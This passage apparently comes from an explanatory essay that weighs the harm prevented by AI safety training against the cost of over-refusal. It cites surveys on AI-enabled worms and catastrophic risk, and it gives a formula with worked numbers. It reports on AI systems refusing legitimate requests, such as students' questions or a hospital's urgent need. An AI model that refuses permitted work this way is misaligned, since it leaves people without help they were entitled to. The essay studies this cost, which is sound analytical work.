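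The harm from computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, is slightly easier to estimate because destructive ones such as WannaCry and NotPetya have already struck. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters about a scenario where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the kind of attack code that such worms need. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. But the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so even where they agreed that an ability was dangerous, they did not agree on how much harm refusals would prevent.

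Broader surveys are even harder to convert into an estimate. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, who asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts estimated a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. This estimate combines an ability with an outcome and doesn't specify which safeguards are in place, so it can't serve as p, the chance that a useful answer leads to harm.

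Some people doubt that breaking a risk into parts improves on asking experts for a total. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, another LessWrong post, argued that the parts affect one another. More attackers appear when an attack is very profitable, and defenders improve once their losses mount, so multiplying fixed averages gives the wrong answer. This is a fair criticism of the misuse formula too. Still, separate parts let readers see where experts disagree and change one assumption at a time. Righetti's reviewers gave both kinds of estimate, so readers can check one against the other.

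### Subtracting the cost of refusals

A net estimate subtracts the harm that safety training causes, including the cost of over-refusal. For legitimate requests, the calculation resembles the misuse formula:

cost = L × (r1 − r0) × (1 − z) × v

L is the number of legitimate requests, r1 and r0 are the shares refused with and without safety training, z is the share of wrongly refused users who find help elsewhere, and v is the average loss to those who don't.

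Suppose the service in the first example also receives 10 million legitimate requests, again an invented number. If safety training makes it refuse an extra 0.5% of them, or 50,000, and 90% of those users find help elsewhere, 5,000 go without. The training prevents about 2.2 harms, so it does more good than damage only if the average harm is more than about 2,300 times as bad as the average unanswered request, which is easily true of a death but not of an insulting message.

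Counting substitution for attackers but not for legitimate users would bias the result against safety training. An attacker has a strong reason to keep looking, while a student with an innocent chemistry question may give up. If so, using a single substitution rate for both groups would underestimate how much refusals hurt legitimate users and overestimate how much harm they prevent.

Losses differ greatly between users, which the average doesn't show. Most refusals waste a few minutes, but one that delays a hospital's response to a break-in could do more damage than thousands of others combined.

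The risk of catastrophe can dominate the calculation in the other direction. An estimate of 1,200 expected deaths a year would make almost any amount of inconvenience look worth accepting, even though the estimate depends on the least certain inputs. But it justifies only the refusals that lower the risk of a catastrophe. A developer should therefore calculate the balance separately for each subject, so that the possible benefit of withholding virology protocols doesn't make refusals to write violent fiction look worthwhile.
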